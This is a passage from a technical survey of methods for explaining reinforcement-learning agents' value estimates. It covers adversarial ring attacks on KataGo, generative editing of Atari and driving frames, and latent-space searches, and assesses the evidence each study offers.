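All of this depends on the examiner, which can be wrong in two ways. Its value might barely change when an added stone matters, in which case the attack would count a real change in value as critic error. The amateurs' check helps to exclude this. The examiner might also make the same error as the target. The examiner's value would then change by more than 0.1, and the search would reject a real critic error. The amateurs couldn't detect such cases because they saw only the successful attacks. Shared errors are especially likely when the target is KataGo's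 own network, since the examiner's search also relies on a KataGo network.

A longer search doesn't guarantee a correct evaluation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained programs to find and exploit KataGo's weaknesses by playing against it. The programs' best-known strategy is to lure KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones and then capture the ring. In one game, KataGo failed to protect such a ring even with 10 million simulations per move, 12,500 times as many as Lan and colleagues' examiner used.

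Like any strong search, the examiner also estimates the value under strong play, not the true value under the target program's own policy.

### Newer Go networks

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. But a newly trained attacker that used a larger ring beat a KataGo network from May 2024 in 56% of games, even though KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move.

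Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence: nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. The final attacker still won 42% of games at the same search setting. A new attacker that had used less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of games when the defender ran 512 simulations.

Changing the network's design has produced mixed results. Most Go networks of the time combined information from neighbouring points layer by layer, which might make it hard to recognize a ring that stretches across the board. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can relate distant points directly. *ResTNet* (2024) combined the two designs and substantially reduced an existing ring attacker's success rate from 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level Go program based on a transformer and found that ring attacks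 still beat it. Their other experiments suggest caution about defences tested only against old attackers, because further training raised one attacker's win rate against an improved KataGo network from 0% to 92%.

KataGo adopted transformers in 2026. An announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reports stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. It doesn't report any tests with irrelevant stones or trained attackers.

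The later experiments measure who wins a whole game, which depends on the choice of moves and the search as well as the value network. They don't repeat Lan and colleagues' test, so the 99% and 58% figures apply to the KataGo of 2022 and could be too high or too low for current versions. A rerun should use an examiner whose network differs from the target's, so that the two are less likely to share errors. They could still share some, because many separately trained Go programs have the same weakness with rings.

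## Generating altered game frames

A program can remove a rook from a chess position because the position is stored as a list of pieces. Many agents receive only images, which contain no such list. Agents that play Atari games, for example, commonly receive grayscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels. Each frame consists of 7,056 brightness values, and almost every combination of values looks like static.

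If an analyst already suspects that an object matters, erasing it may be enough to test the suspicion. In an example from the submarine game Seaquest, *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) removes a shark, and the agent moves down and to the right instead of moving down and firing. An open-ended search also has to produce scenes that nobody thought of, so researchers train a generator on recorded frames and search its latent vectors instead of pixels.

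### What a search over pixels finds

The direct approach is activation maximization, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts every pixel to raise a chosen output of the network. With some smoothing, this can produce recognizable pictures from image classifiers. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) tried it on an Atari agent in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, but the resulting images strongly activated the network while looking nothing like the game. Blurring, random shifts, rotations and crops did not help.

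*Understanding RL Vision* describes the same failure in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin. The method produced only "featureless clouds of color", and trying many variations made no noticeable difference. Rupprecht and colleagues suggest that the agent's network has not learned features complex enough to rebuild a scene. The CoinRun study's explanation is instead that a network can solve the game by picking out small configurations of pixels, and that these shortcuts behave unpredictably on images from outside the game.

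Shortcuts like these can also cause critic errors on real frames. CoinRun gives a reward only for reaching the coin, so the value estimate is roughly the chance of finishing the level. At one point the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another point it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. A search that can set every pixel freely has far more opportunities to trigger such mistakes.

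### A generator that keeps what the agent uses

Rupprecht and colleagues recorded 10,000 frames while the agent played, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step. They used the frames to train a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder turns a frame into a mean and a spread for each of 100 latent numbers. The decoder takes a vector drawn from that distribution and turns it back into a frame. Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

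L(s) = Lₚ(s) + η·Lₐ(s) + λ·KL.

The KL term penalizes latent distributions that differ from a standard normal distribution, so that a vector drawn from the standard normal will usually decode to something like a game frame.

The first term, Lₚ, is the squared difference between each original pixel and its reconstruction, weighted by the agent's saliency. A pixel's saliency is the size of the gradient of the agent's output with respect to that pixel, as a share of the total across all pixels. An ordinary autoencoder weights all pixels equally, so if the ball in Pong covers 4 of the 7,056 pixels, it gets 0.06% of the weight, and leaving it out barely increases the loss. With saliency weighting, the ball gets 50% of the weight if it accounts for half of the agent's total gradient.

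The second term is the agent-perception loss:

Lₐ(s) = ‖A(s) − A(ŝ)‖²,

where ŝ is the reconstruction and A is the agent's output, such as its list of action values. This term penalizes a reconstruction that looks right but leads the agent to a different output.

After training, the search adjusts a latent distribution, starting from a random one, to minimize an objective plus a penalty for straying from the bell curve. Three of the paper's seven objectives use a soft maximum of the action values q₁, …, qₘ, which has a smooth gradient:

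smax(q) = Σ qᵢ·exp(βqᵢ) / Σ exp(βqᵢ).

With β = 10, the soft maximum of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 is 0.89. The corresponding soft minimum is −smax(−q). The three objectives use them as follows:

- To find states with poor prospects, lower the soft maximum, so that even the best action has a low value.
- To find states with good prospects, raise the soft minimum, so that even the worst action has a high value.
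- To find critical states, widen the gap between the two, so that one action is very good and another very bad.

(The search minimizes, so code needs a minus sign in front of the published formulas for the second and third objectives.)

In a Q-learning agent, the highest action value is also the value estimate for the state, so the first objective searches for a low value estimate. The second objective is stricter than a search for a high value estimate. If the ball in Pong is about to pass the paddle and only moving up will return it, the state may have a high value even though the worst action loses the point. A search for a high value estimate should raise the soft maximum of the action values instead.

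### Playing through the generator

Rupprecht and colleagues tested how much the generator preserves by having the agent play whole games with reconstructions instead of the real frames. If the generator drops something the agent needs, the score should fall. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

| What the agent receives | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
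| Reconstructions from an ordinary autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Reconstructions with saliency weighting only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Reconstructions with saliency weighting and the agent-perception loss | 14 | 109 | 31 |

The full method recovers everything the ordinary autoencoder loses in Pong, but only 5 of the 38 points it loses in Q*bert, so success in one game does not guarantee success in another.

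A good score shows that the reconstructions have the right effect on this agent, but they may not look right to a person. The agent-perception loss, which accounts for the last 10 points in Pong, would be low for either a clear ball or a faint pattern that happens to affect the network as a ball does. Replaying the game with a separately trained agent would help tell these apart, because the faint pattern is less likely to work on both agents.

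The test also covers only reconstructions of frames the agent visited, and the frames that the search produces can be quite different. In the driving simulator that Rupprecht and colleagues also used, 73% of generated frames differed from the nearest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels. They present this as evidence that the generator creates new situations, but a garbled frame would also count as new by this measure.

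A more direct version of the test for a critic is to run it on held-out frames and on their reconstructions, and measure how much the two value estimates typically differ. If reconstruction alone shifts the estimate by 0.1, a 0.1 shift in a generated frame is little evidence that the edit affected the estimate.

### Two flaws, and the evidence for them

In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. When Rupprecht and colleagues searched for generated frames in which a given action had a high value, many showed a nearly empty oxygen meter. That makes sense for moving up, but it happened for every other action too. They concluded that the agent had not learned to surface, then watched it play and found that suffocation was its main cause of death.

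The observed deaths are strong evidence of the flaw, stronger than the generated frames alone. An agent that often suffocates records many low-oxygen frames, and a generator trained on its play will tend to produce such frames whatever the objective. Drawing samples with no objective and counting those with an empty oxygen meter would show how much the search added. The Atari agents also had a discount factor of 0.95, so even an accurate critic would respond weakly to oxygen that will run out much later.

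In the second case, Rupprecht and colleagues trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed the road only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They generated states with a low expected return. The 16 published samples show other cars, traffic lights and intersections, but none shows the car about to hit a person. The researchers inferred that the agent did not recognize the danger to pedestrians. When they moved the agent to a simulator where pedestrians crossed while looking at their phones, it ran over the pedestrians.

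The inference from the samples is doubtful because the generator's training frames came from the same agent driving among the same careful pedestrians, so they would have contained few collisions, if any. A generator with no examples of a person in front of a moving car will rarely draw one, even if the critic would give such a frame a very low estimate. We would therefore expect collisions to be missing from the samples whether or not the critic responds to pedestrians. The sample is also small. If 10% of low-value states should show a near-collision, 16 independent samples would contain none about 19% of the time.

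Tests in the second simulator confirmed that the agent drives dangerously, but they did not show that its critic ignores pedestrians. In an actor-critic agent like this one, the critic might give a low value estimate just before an impact even though the policy fails to brake.

Editing the input directly would be a better test. The agent's input labelled every pixel by category, so an analyst could draw a person in the car's path in each frame, then draw the same person on the pavement instead, and compare the two value estimates. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) runs a similar test on driving policies. It removes pedestrians from real camera frames, confirms each removal with an object detector and measures how the plans of six released policies change.

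### Starting from a query frame

Rupprecht and colleagues' search produces a frame from scratch. It can show what kind of scene the critic rates highly, but there is no original to compare it with, so it does not give a smallest change. To turn it into a counterfactual search, an analyst can encode the query frame s to get its latent vector x₀, start from there and penalize distance from it:

minimize max(0, ε − u·[V̂(g(x)) − V̂(g(x₀))])² + λ‖x − x₀‖².

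Here g is the decoder, and ε and u are the size and direction of the requested change, as before. The first part is zero once the change is large enough.

The comparison uses the reconstruction g(x₀) rather than the original frame because encoding and decoding alone can shift the value estimate. Suppose the critic gives 0.50 for the original, 0.42 for its reconstruction and 0.30 for the edited frame. The edit accounts for −0.12 of the −0.20 change, and the generator's inaccuracy accounts for the other −0.08. Reporting all three estimates lets readers separate the two effects.

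### Separating the action from the scene

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) start from a query frame and look for a small change that makes the agent take a different action. Their generator takes the agent's action probabilities and an encoding of the scene as inputs. Changing the probabilities while keeping the encoding fixed should change only the parts of the frame that are relevant to the action.

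An encoding good enough to rebuild the frame already contains whatever determined the action, so the generator can produce the frame without using its second input. Olson and colleagues prevent this with a discriminator, a network trained to predict the action probabilities from the encoding. They train the encoder to make the discriminator's predictions as uncertain as possible. The resulting encoding, a list of 16 numbers, is action-invariant, meaning that it ideally contains no information about what the agent will do. The edits are almost invisible if this pressure on the encoder is too weak, and the frames become distorted if it is too strong.

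To produce a counterfactual for a chosen action, the method has three steps:

1. Take the 256 numbers in the agent's last hidden layer and compress them into a smaller latent space, trained so that nearby points stay realistic.
2. Move through that space by gradient descent to a nearby point where the chosen action is more probable.
3. Convert that point into action probabilities and pass them to the generator along with the encoding of the original frame.

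The second step avoids setting the chosen action's probability to 1, because that could give the generator an input unlike any it was trained on.

Olson and colleagues tested the results on people who were not machine learning experts. In the first study, 30 participants rated Space Invaders frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, counterfactual frames 4.00, and frames from a simplified version of the method 1.93. The difference between real and counterfactual frames was not statistically significant, but a gap of almost a full point doesn't suggest that they looked equally real.

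In the second study, participants had to identify which of two agents was defective. The agents had similar scores, but one could not see its own ship. After watching videos, 17 of 30 participants (57%) chose correctly, and none could name the flaw. After seeing counterfactual frames, 27 (90%) chose correctly, and 60% could name the flaw. Another 30 participants instead saw the most similar recorded frame in which the agent had acted differently. Their success rate went from 63% to 47%, a drop that could be due to chance, and 17% named the flaw.

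The recorded frames were all genuine, but many differed from the query in so many ways that participants couldn't tell which difference mattered. The generated frames for the defective agent never moved the ship, which made the flaw visible. However, Olson and colleagues used a stronger setting for the defective agent's generator to make its edits easier to see. This could have helped people pick out that agent, though it is less likely to explain how they identified the ship.

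### Translating frames from one action to another

Training does not directly penalize Olson and colleagues' generator for producing a frame that fails to change the action. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) tested the generator on three Pacman agents and two Space Invaders agents, and its frames led to the requested action in only 17% to 28% of cases. A frame drawn at random from a test set balanced across actions would succeed about 20% of the time with five possible actions and about 17% with six. Only one of the five results is clearly above the rate expected by chance.

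Their own method treats the task as image translation, like turning horses into zebras in photographs. Each action defines a domain, the set of all frames in which the agent takes that action, and the generator learns to translate frames between domains. Its training loss has three parts. The first rewards frames that a discriminator can't distinguish from real ones. The second rewards frames that the discriminator assigns to the requested action. The third penalizes any difference between the original frame and the result of translating it to the new action and back, which discourages unnecessary changes.

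This raised the success rate to between 46% and 70%. Part of the gain came from how Huber and colleagues selected training frames. They removed duplicates and frames where the action was random, and balanced the number of frames for each action. Without these steps, the rate for one Pacman agent fell from 59% to 45%.

In a user study, 81 people tried to identify what mattered most to each Pacman agent. The average score out of 3 was 0.8 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with those from the earlier method and 1.65 with the new ones. Neither kind helped people choose the right agent for a task, and some participants complained about visual artifacts.

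Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, report a very different success rate for Olson and colleagues' method, between 71% and 100% across Atari games and a highway simulator. Differences in agents and settings may explain part of the conflict. But Samadi and colleagues also found that in Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman the generator kept producing the same scenes. A generator that has memorized one reliable frame for each action can reach 100% validity while ignoring the query state, so validity has to be read together with proximity. In Ms. Pacman, with a Q-learning agent, the edits made by Olson and colleagues' method were about ten times as large as SAFE-RL's, though SAFE-RL succeeded in only 42% of cases.

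### What has to change to target a value

The methods of Olson et al. and Huber et al. both target actions. Olson et al. mention the value network as a possible extension. Their agent would make this easy, since its value estimate and action probabilities come from the same final layer and the same 256 hidden numbers. The table lists the replacements each method needs to target value estimates instead.

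| Method | Part that refers to the agent's actions | Replacement for a value target |
|---|---|---|
| Rupprecht and colleagues | Saliency, agent-perception loss and search objective use the policy or action values | Use the critic's gradient and output in all three, and start from the query frame |
| Olson and colleagues | Discriminator predicts action probabilities; generator receives altered probabilities | Discriminator predicts the value estimate; generator receives the requested value |
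| Huber and colleagues | One domain for each action | One domain for each band of value estimates, such as low, middle and high |

Changing the target from an action to a value estimate would simplify Olson and colleagues' method in one way, because the generator could receive the requested value directly. Any single number within the critic's usual range is a normal output, whereas a list of action probabilities can be an unrealistic combination. But the change would also make the task harder, because the value estimate may depend on most of the screen, including how many enemies remain, while an action may depend on one nearby enemy. An encoding that contains no information about the value would have to omit all of that, and the generator could then redraw it.

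As with flips, a trivial edit can move a frame into a new value band, so success should still require a change of at least ε. The training set also needs balancing, because most frames may have similar estimates, as in the late stages of Crafter.

Another choice is whether to train the generator with the critic itself. Huber and colleagues' generator learns from a discriminator that imitates the agent's choices, while SAFE-RL's training loss includes the agent's own output. Using the agent's output should make the generator reach the requested value more often, but it also trains the generator to exploit the critic's errors. This is the selection effect again, spread over the whole training run. Learning from an imitation makes it harder for the generator to exploit errors peculiar to the critic.

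### Edits that hold across several frames

A single frame can't show which way a ball is moving, so most Atari agents receive the latest four frames together. An edit has to be consistent across all of them. Suppose a ball moves right by 3 pixels per frame and appears at columns 31, 34, 37 and 40. If an edit moves it to column 50 in the last frame only, it appears to jump 13 pixels in one step. The critic may then respond to the impossible motion rather than the new position. Shifting the ball right by 10 pixels in all four frames keeps its speed the same.

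Olson and colleagues' generator works on only the current frame, although their agent receives four frames. Huber and colleagues also generate one frame and stack four copies of it to run the agent, so nothing moves in the agent's input. A motionless ball in front of the paddle may never occur in play, and the value of that state is unclear because the frames don't show whether the ball is approaching the paddle or moving away.

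An analyst who has only a single-frame generator can at least measure the effect of the freeze. Write V̂(s) for the estimate from the real stack and V̂₄(s) for the estimate from four copies of its last frame. Then

V̂₄(s′) − V̂(s) = [V̂₄(s′) − V̂₄(s)] + [V̂₄(s) − V̂(s)].

The first bracket is the effect of the edit when both scenes are frozen, and the second is the effect of freezing the original. If freezing lowers the estimate from 0.6 to 0.3 and the edited stack gives 0.2, the edit accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.4 drop. The edit may also have a different effect in a moving scene.

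SAFE-RL generates all four frames at once. It uses a saliency map to discourage changes to pixels that the agent's network responds to weakly. In the highway simulator, this cut the share of altered pixels from 78% to 55%. The restriction makes edits easier to read, but if the saliency map misses something the critic uses, the search is less likely to find it.

Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, in *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, trained a generator to imitate longer sequences of an agent interacting with its environment, then searched its latent space for sequences with a high or low value estimate. They also searched for sequences in which the estimate rises or falls between the first half and the second. The method is a direct precedent for generating states that target a value estimate, and it suits agents with memory, whose estimates depend on more than the last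 few frames. Like Rupprecht and colleagues' search, it produces new scenes rather than editing a given one.

The CoinRun study avoids the problem by painting the agent's horizontal and vertical speed into the corner of each input image as two shaded squares, so a single frame is enough. An edit to the agent's motion then has to change those squares too.

When the game's internal state is accessible, the safest method is to edit it a few steps earlier and let the game draw the frames. This guarantees correct motion and lets the analyst continue the game from the result.

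### Objects that appear and disappear

Saliency weighting is one way to keep objects from disappearing in generated frames. Olson and colleagues use another, loss clipping, which ignores a pixel's remaining error during training once its brightness is within about 2 levels (out of 255) of the correct value. Without clipping, tiny improvements to thousands of background pixels would outweigh the error from omitting a single bullet. Even with clipping, shots in Space Invaders occasionally vanished.

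Generators also add things. One of Olson and colleagues' Seaquest frames contains two submarines, although no frame in the training data did. When Samadi and colleagues applied the same method to Pong, it drew two paddles, faded the ball and changed the score from 7–0 to 7–1. Any of these side effects could change a value estimate. If the requested edit lowers the paddle but the ball also disappears, either change could explain the new estimate.

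An analyst could catch many such cases by listing the objects in the original, reconstructed and edited frames. The analyst can also undo the differences one at a time, for example by pasting the original ball back into the edited frame, and see how much of the change in the value estimate remains.

### Newer generators

Recent work has moved from altering single frames towards modelling how the environment changes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on recorded steps in reverse order. Given an outcome the user wanted and the action that leads to it, the model generates the state that should have come before. In a study with 70 people, the agent failed at a task in a modified version of Crafter because an object had been moved, removed or blocked. Participants who saw the generated states were significantly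 better at identifying the cause.

The agent had never seen such changes in training, so the reverse model could show what the agent was used to. But the reverse model's training includes no penalty for the size of the edit and no check that the agent would take the desired action. Both would have to be added to produce a value counterfactual.

*Look Back* (2026) addresses unwanted changes more directly. It uses a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in stages, to generate frames showing how the browser game Chrome Dino would have continued after a different action. The game places obstacles at random regardless of the agent's actions, so they should stay the same in the generated frames. The paper measures how much the obstacles' pixels differ from the real ones. The same check would work for an edit meant to change a value estimate, using any part of the frame that the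 edit should leave unchanged.

*RACCER* (2023) uses a tree search, rather than image generation, to find counterfactual states that the agent can easily reach. In a user study, people found its explanations more useful and complete than those of GANterfactual-RL. The experiments used small grid environments, where this search is much easier than in a game with thousands of possible scenes.

In driving research, general-purpose image editors are replacing generators trained for one environment. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), a detector lists the objects in a front-camera image, a vision-language model proposes at most one change, and a diffusion editor draws it. The planner then runs again with every other input fixed. Because the editor was trained on far more than one agent's recordings, it can add a pedestrian where the agent never encountered one.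 That removes the main objection to the earlier pedestrian test, but the critic may be no more reliable on the new image.

These driving studies measure changes in the planned route, not in a value estimate, but one of their methods would transfer easily. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes an object named as relevant in the model's output and compares the resulting change in the route with the change caused by blanking the cameras. An analyst could likewise scale a change in the value estimate against the change caused by a blank frame. However, a blank frame is unfamiliar input, so the critic's value estimate for it may be mostly error, and the scale is best used for comparing edits.

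## Moving through a latent space towards a higher or lower value

With a generator that turns latent vectors into states, an analyst still has to choose how to move from the query state's vector to one with a higher or lower value, and how to check that the value has changed. The closest published precedent for critics is by Yeh and colleagues, who compared three ways of moving but checked most of the results with a substitute for the critic.

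### An autoencoder that also predicts the value estimate

Yeh and colleagues designed their method for an inspector who has recordings of an agent but may not be able to run the agent or its environment. They trained a variational autoencoder, the kind of generator that Rupprecht and colleagues used, on 1,000 recorded episodes from each of three environments. Besides the decoder g, three further networks read the latent vector z and predict properties of the agent at that moment:

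- its value estimate
- its confidence, which is high when the agent strongly prefers some actions to others
- its riskiness, which is the gap between the highest-valued and lowest-valued outcomes of its next action.

All the parts are trained together, so z has to hold the information used by the predictors as well as the decoder. This should help preserve small objects that affect the value estimate but that an ordinary autoencoder might drop.

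The simplest environment is Cartpole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright and the observation is four numbers. In Canniballs, a grid game, a ball eats weaker entities and avoids stronger ones. The third environment is a custom scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II, where the agent destroys enemy forces and captures sites that supply reinforcements.

Each method was tested on 600 queries per environment, 100 for raising and 100 for lowering each of the three variables. Queries required a change of two standard deviations in the value estimate, as mentioned earlier, or of 0.5 in confidence or riskiness, which are on a scale from −1 to 1.

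### Three ways to reach a different value

The simplest method is to search the training records for the state closest to the query that has the required value. This state is certain to be genuine, and the critic's estimate for it is already recorded. However, the nearest suitable record may look nothing like the query.

Interpolation uses that recorded state as a destination. It encodes the query as z_q and the recorded state as z_n, then moves along the line between them:

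z = z_q + α(z_n − z_q), with α rising from 0 to 1.

It stops at the first point where the predicted value meets the target. If only the destination itself does so, the attempt counts as a failure. (The formula printed in the paper, α(z_n − z_q) + (1 − α)z_q, ends at z_n − z_q instead of z_n. With z_q = 2 and z_n = 4, it stays at 2 for every α.)

The gradient method has no destination. Writing P(z) for the predicted value, it repeats the step

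z ← z + u·λ₁·∇P(z),

where u is the direction of the requested change, as before, and λ₁ sets the step size. It stops when P(z) meets the target or after 1,000 steps.

Interpolation and gradient steps can both produce strange states, so Yeh and colleagues added a plausibility adjustment. Autoencoders tend to rebuild their input from familiar elements, so if passing a generated state through the autoencoder again changes it a lot, the state is probably unusual. The size of that change is the anomaly score, and the adjustment moves z in a direction that should reduce it. The gradient method makes this adjustment after every step, and interpolation makes it once at the end.

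### Close to the query or close to the records

The table gives the average results for all three methods. Each difference is the count of changed categories plus the normalized changes in numbers, so differences are only comparable within an environment.

| Environment | Method | Difference from query | Anomaly score | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Nearest record | 1.28 | 0.11 | 100% |
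| Cartpole | Interpolation | 0.86 | 0.07 | 50% |
| Cartpole | Gradient steps | 0.99 | 0.31 | 98% |
| Canniballs | Nearest record | 1,755 | 0.00 | 67% |
| Canniballs | Interpolation | 5.5 | 0.20 | 67% |
| Canniballs | Gradient steps | 18.9 | 12.6 | 99% |
| StarCraft II | Nearest record | 1,746 | 7.5 | 100% |
| StarCraft II | Interpolation | 1,235 | 30.4 | 67% |
| StarCraft II | Gradient steps | 83 | 33.7 | 97% |

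In StarCraft, gradient steps produced states about 21 times closer to the query than the nearest suitable records, with 83 differences rather than 1,746. But their anomaly score was 4.5 times as high. The records are real states, so their score of 7.5 serves as a baseline, and a score well above it suggests that a state may be unrealistic. The records differ from the query in too many ways to interpret, as did the recorded frames in Olson and colleagues' user study. The generated states have a more manageable number of differences, but some of these may be drawing errors.

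These averages pool the three variables, so they are hard to apply to critics. A method with a 67% success rate could have solved two thirds of the queries about each variable, or every query about two of them and none about the third. The third could be the value estimate, which is the variable that matters here.

Yeh and colleagues also labelled StarCraft scenes as normal or anomalous, looking for mistakes such as half-drawn units or two copies of a unique building. They chose the anomaly score that best separated the two groups, and it classified 95% of test scenes correctly. They used it to count anomalies with and without the adjustment, and with an autoencoder trained before its predictors.

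| Training | Adjustment | Interpolation: anomalies | Interpolation: valid | Gradient steps: anomalies | Gradient steps: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Yes | 4 | 67% | 46 | 97% |
| Joint | No | 20 | 69% | 48 | 97% |
| Separate | Yes | 69 | 44% | 107 | 81% |
| Separate | No | 150 | 59% | 107 | 81% |

The adjustment cut anomalies from 20 to 4 for interpolation, but only from 48 to 46 for gradient steps. This is likely because interpolation tries a range of adjustment sizes and keeps the one with the lowest anomaly score, while the gradient method uses a fixed size and then takes another step towards the target. The improvement for interpolation may also look larger than it is, because the adjustment minimizes nearly the same quantity that the anomaly count is based on.

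The adjustment can also undo the change in value. Interpolation adjusts z after the predicted value has met the target. With separate training, this step cut the share of valid results from 59% to 44%, so an analyst should check validity again after any adjustment.

Joint training helped gradient steps more, cutting anomalies from 107 to 46. The separately trained predictors were about as accurate as the jointly trained ones, so a predictor's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a search using it will work.

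Research on world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions, also suggests that joint training helps but has limits. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, point out that a latent space trained on appearance can merge futures that look alike but end differently. In a simulated kitchen, choosing a future with a high predicted value but a low actual one accounted for 31.5% of planning failures in a model trained mainly to reconstruct observations, 24.8% when the model also learned to predict reward and value, and 9.7% in a model that also learned to keep futures with different outcomes apart.

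### The predictor is not the critic

The main weakness of Yeh and colleagues' evaluation is its test of whether a generated state is valid. For interpolation and gradient steps, the test uses P(z), the autoencoder's own prediction, as a surrogate for the critic's estimate, and never runs the critic on the decoded state. A success rate of 97% therefore means that the search moved P(z) far enough in 97% of cases, but it does not show how often the critic's estimate moved.

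The surrogate's and the critic's value estimates can differ because the surrogate takes the latent vector as input, while the critic would take the state decoded from it. For example, z might encode an extra capturable site strongly enough to raise the predicted value, but too weakly for the site to appear in the decoded state. The edited state would then not show why the predicted value rose.

The surrogate also makes ordinary prediction errors. Yeh and colleagues report a mean squared error below 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. A value of 0.1 would correspond to a typical miss of about 0.32, more than half the change they required in confidence and riskiness. The actual error may be much lower, but it was measured on recorded states, and a search that follows the surrogate's gradient for up to 1,000 steps will tend to find places where the surrogate is unusually wrong.

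This adds a third term to the earlier decomposition. Let r(z) = P(z) − V̂(g(z)) be the surrogate's error, and let s′ = g(z′) and s = g(z_q) be the decoded states. Then

P(z′) − P(z_q) = [Vπ(s′) − Vπ(s)] + [e(s′) − e(s)] + [r(z′) − r(z_q)].

The change in the predicted value equals the change in true value plus the changes in critic error and surrogate error. The table shows a made-up case.

| | Query | Edited state | Change |
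|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's predicted value, P | 0.20 | 0.70 | +0.50 |
| Critic's value estimate, V̂ | 0.22 | 0.35 | +0.13 |
| True value under the policy, Vπ | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |

The edit achieves the required change of 0.3 under the surrogate but not under the critic. The surrogate's error accounts for 0.37 of the apparent rise of 0.50, the critic's error for 0.08, and real improvement for only 0.05.

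### Running the critic on the decoded state

The remedy is to decode each candidate and run the critic on the result, a common design outside reinforcement learning. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) writes the general objective for latent searches with the model evaluating the decoded input, and *GenFacts* (2025) does the same for time series. *GenFacts* also reports that starting from the average latent vector of several nearby examples with the desired outcome worked more often, and faster, than starting from the query. This could also make it easier to find valid states for a critic, but an analyst would have to check that these states had not ended up further from the query.

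The change takes little compute for interpolation. Decoding 100 points along the line and running the critic on each takes 100 passes through each network. A gradient search can follow the critic's gradient back through the decoder, as in the search described for game frames.

States made of categories should be rounded before the critic evaluates them. A decoder might output a tile that is 60% grass and 40% water, but the critic has only received tiles that are one or the other, so it should evaluate this tile as grass. Rounding gives the search no useful gradient, so the surrogate can still help propose a direction, as long as the critic evaluates the result.

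*A COLD Approach to Generating Optimal Samples* (2019) uses a jointly trained predictor to score candidate latent vectors, then makes the final choice using the true score of each decoded sample. *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS* (2025) fits its predictors to the original objects instead of their latent vectors. It argues that an autoencoder can distort distances, so a property that changes smoothly between similar objects may change abruptly in the latent space.

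Using the critic to evaluate edited states avoids the surrogate's errors but not the critic's. A search that follows the critic's gradient will favour states whose value the critic overestimates, for the reasons given earlier. Searching with the surrogate and checking with the critic is somewhat safer, because an edit then has to change both networks' estimates. But the surrogate was trained on the critic's outputs, so it probably shares many of the critic's errors.

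If the inspector has only recordings, as Yeh and colleagues assumed, they can't use the critic to check the surrogate's prediction for a new state. Of the three results, only the nearest recorded state then has a known value estimate, and an analyst should present the other two as guesses.

### Penalizing unfamiliar latent vectors

A density penalty can also restrain a gradient search, by pulling it towards parts of the latent space that contain many recorded examples. Białecki, Mastalerz and Zhou (2026), in *Play Like Champions*, used one to suggest how StarCraft II players could turn a loss into a win. Their autoencoder summarizes each player's whole game as 196 numbers, mostly about the economy, and predicts the winner from part of the latent vector. They trained it on 18,780 professional games. The search works the same way as it would with an agent's critic, although this predictor is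 not one.

Each step follows the sum of two gradients:

∇S(z) + λ∇D(z), where D(z) = log Σᵢ exp(−‖z − wᵢ‖² / 2h²).

S(z) is the predictor's score for winning, the wᵢ are the latent vectors of recorded wins, and h sets how close a record has to be to count. The density gradient simplifies to

∇D(z) = (m(z) − z) / h²,

where m(z) is an average of the recorded wins that gives the nearest ones the most weight. The penalty therefore acts like a spring attached to that average. With the settings in the paper, λ = 0.84 and h = 0.65, its pull is about twice the distance to m(z). If the predictor's gradient has a length of 4, the two forces balance about 2 units away. A steeper predictor would drag the search further out, so the penalty limits drift without preventing it.

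On held-out professional games, this gradient search reached a predicted win probability of at least 0.5 in every case, compared with 83% of cases for straight-line interpolation towards the average winning game. But the search passed through much sparser regions of the latent space. Its average log density was −4.63, compared with −3.12 for interpolation, which is about 4.5 times less dense if the logarithms are natural. Białecki and colleagues conclude that the perfect success rate came largely from moving into regions where the predictor is unreliable.

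The way they chose the settings probably contributed. They ran 100 trials with different values of λ, h and the step size, and kept the combination with the highest predicted win probability along the path. This criterion favours the behaviour the penalty is meant to restrain. An analyst examining a critic should choose λ by a separate measure, such as how closely the surrogate's values match the critic's on decoded states.

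Counting only recorded wins also makes the penalty pull towards winning as well as towards familiar games, but there is a good reason for this choice. *Sample-Efficient Optimization in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that in many optimization problems most training examples have low scores, so most of the well-covered latent space decodes to low-scoring objects. If high-value states are rare, a penalty based on all records would tend to pull a search for a high value back towards ordinary states.

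Even a well-chosen density penalty measures only how common similar states are in the autoencoder's training data. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces* (2026) points out that a predictor can be very uncertain in a dense region if nobody has measured the property it predicts there. The critic has a similar problem when its training data differs from the autoencoder's. If the autoencoder learned from the games of a hundred players and the critic from the games of one cautious agent, an all-out attack might lie in a dense part of the latent space but be unlike anything in the critic's training data.

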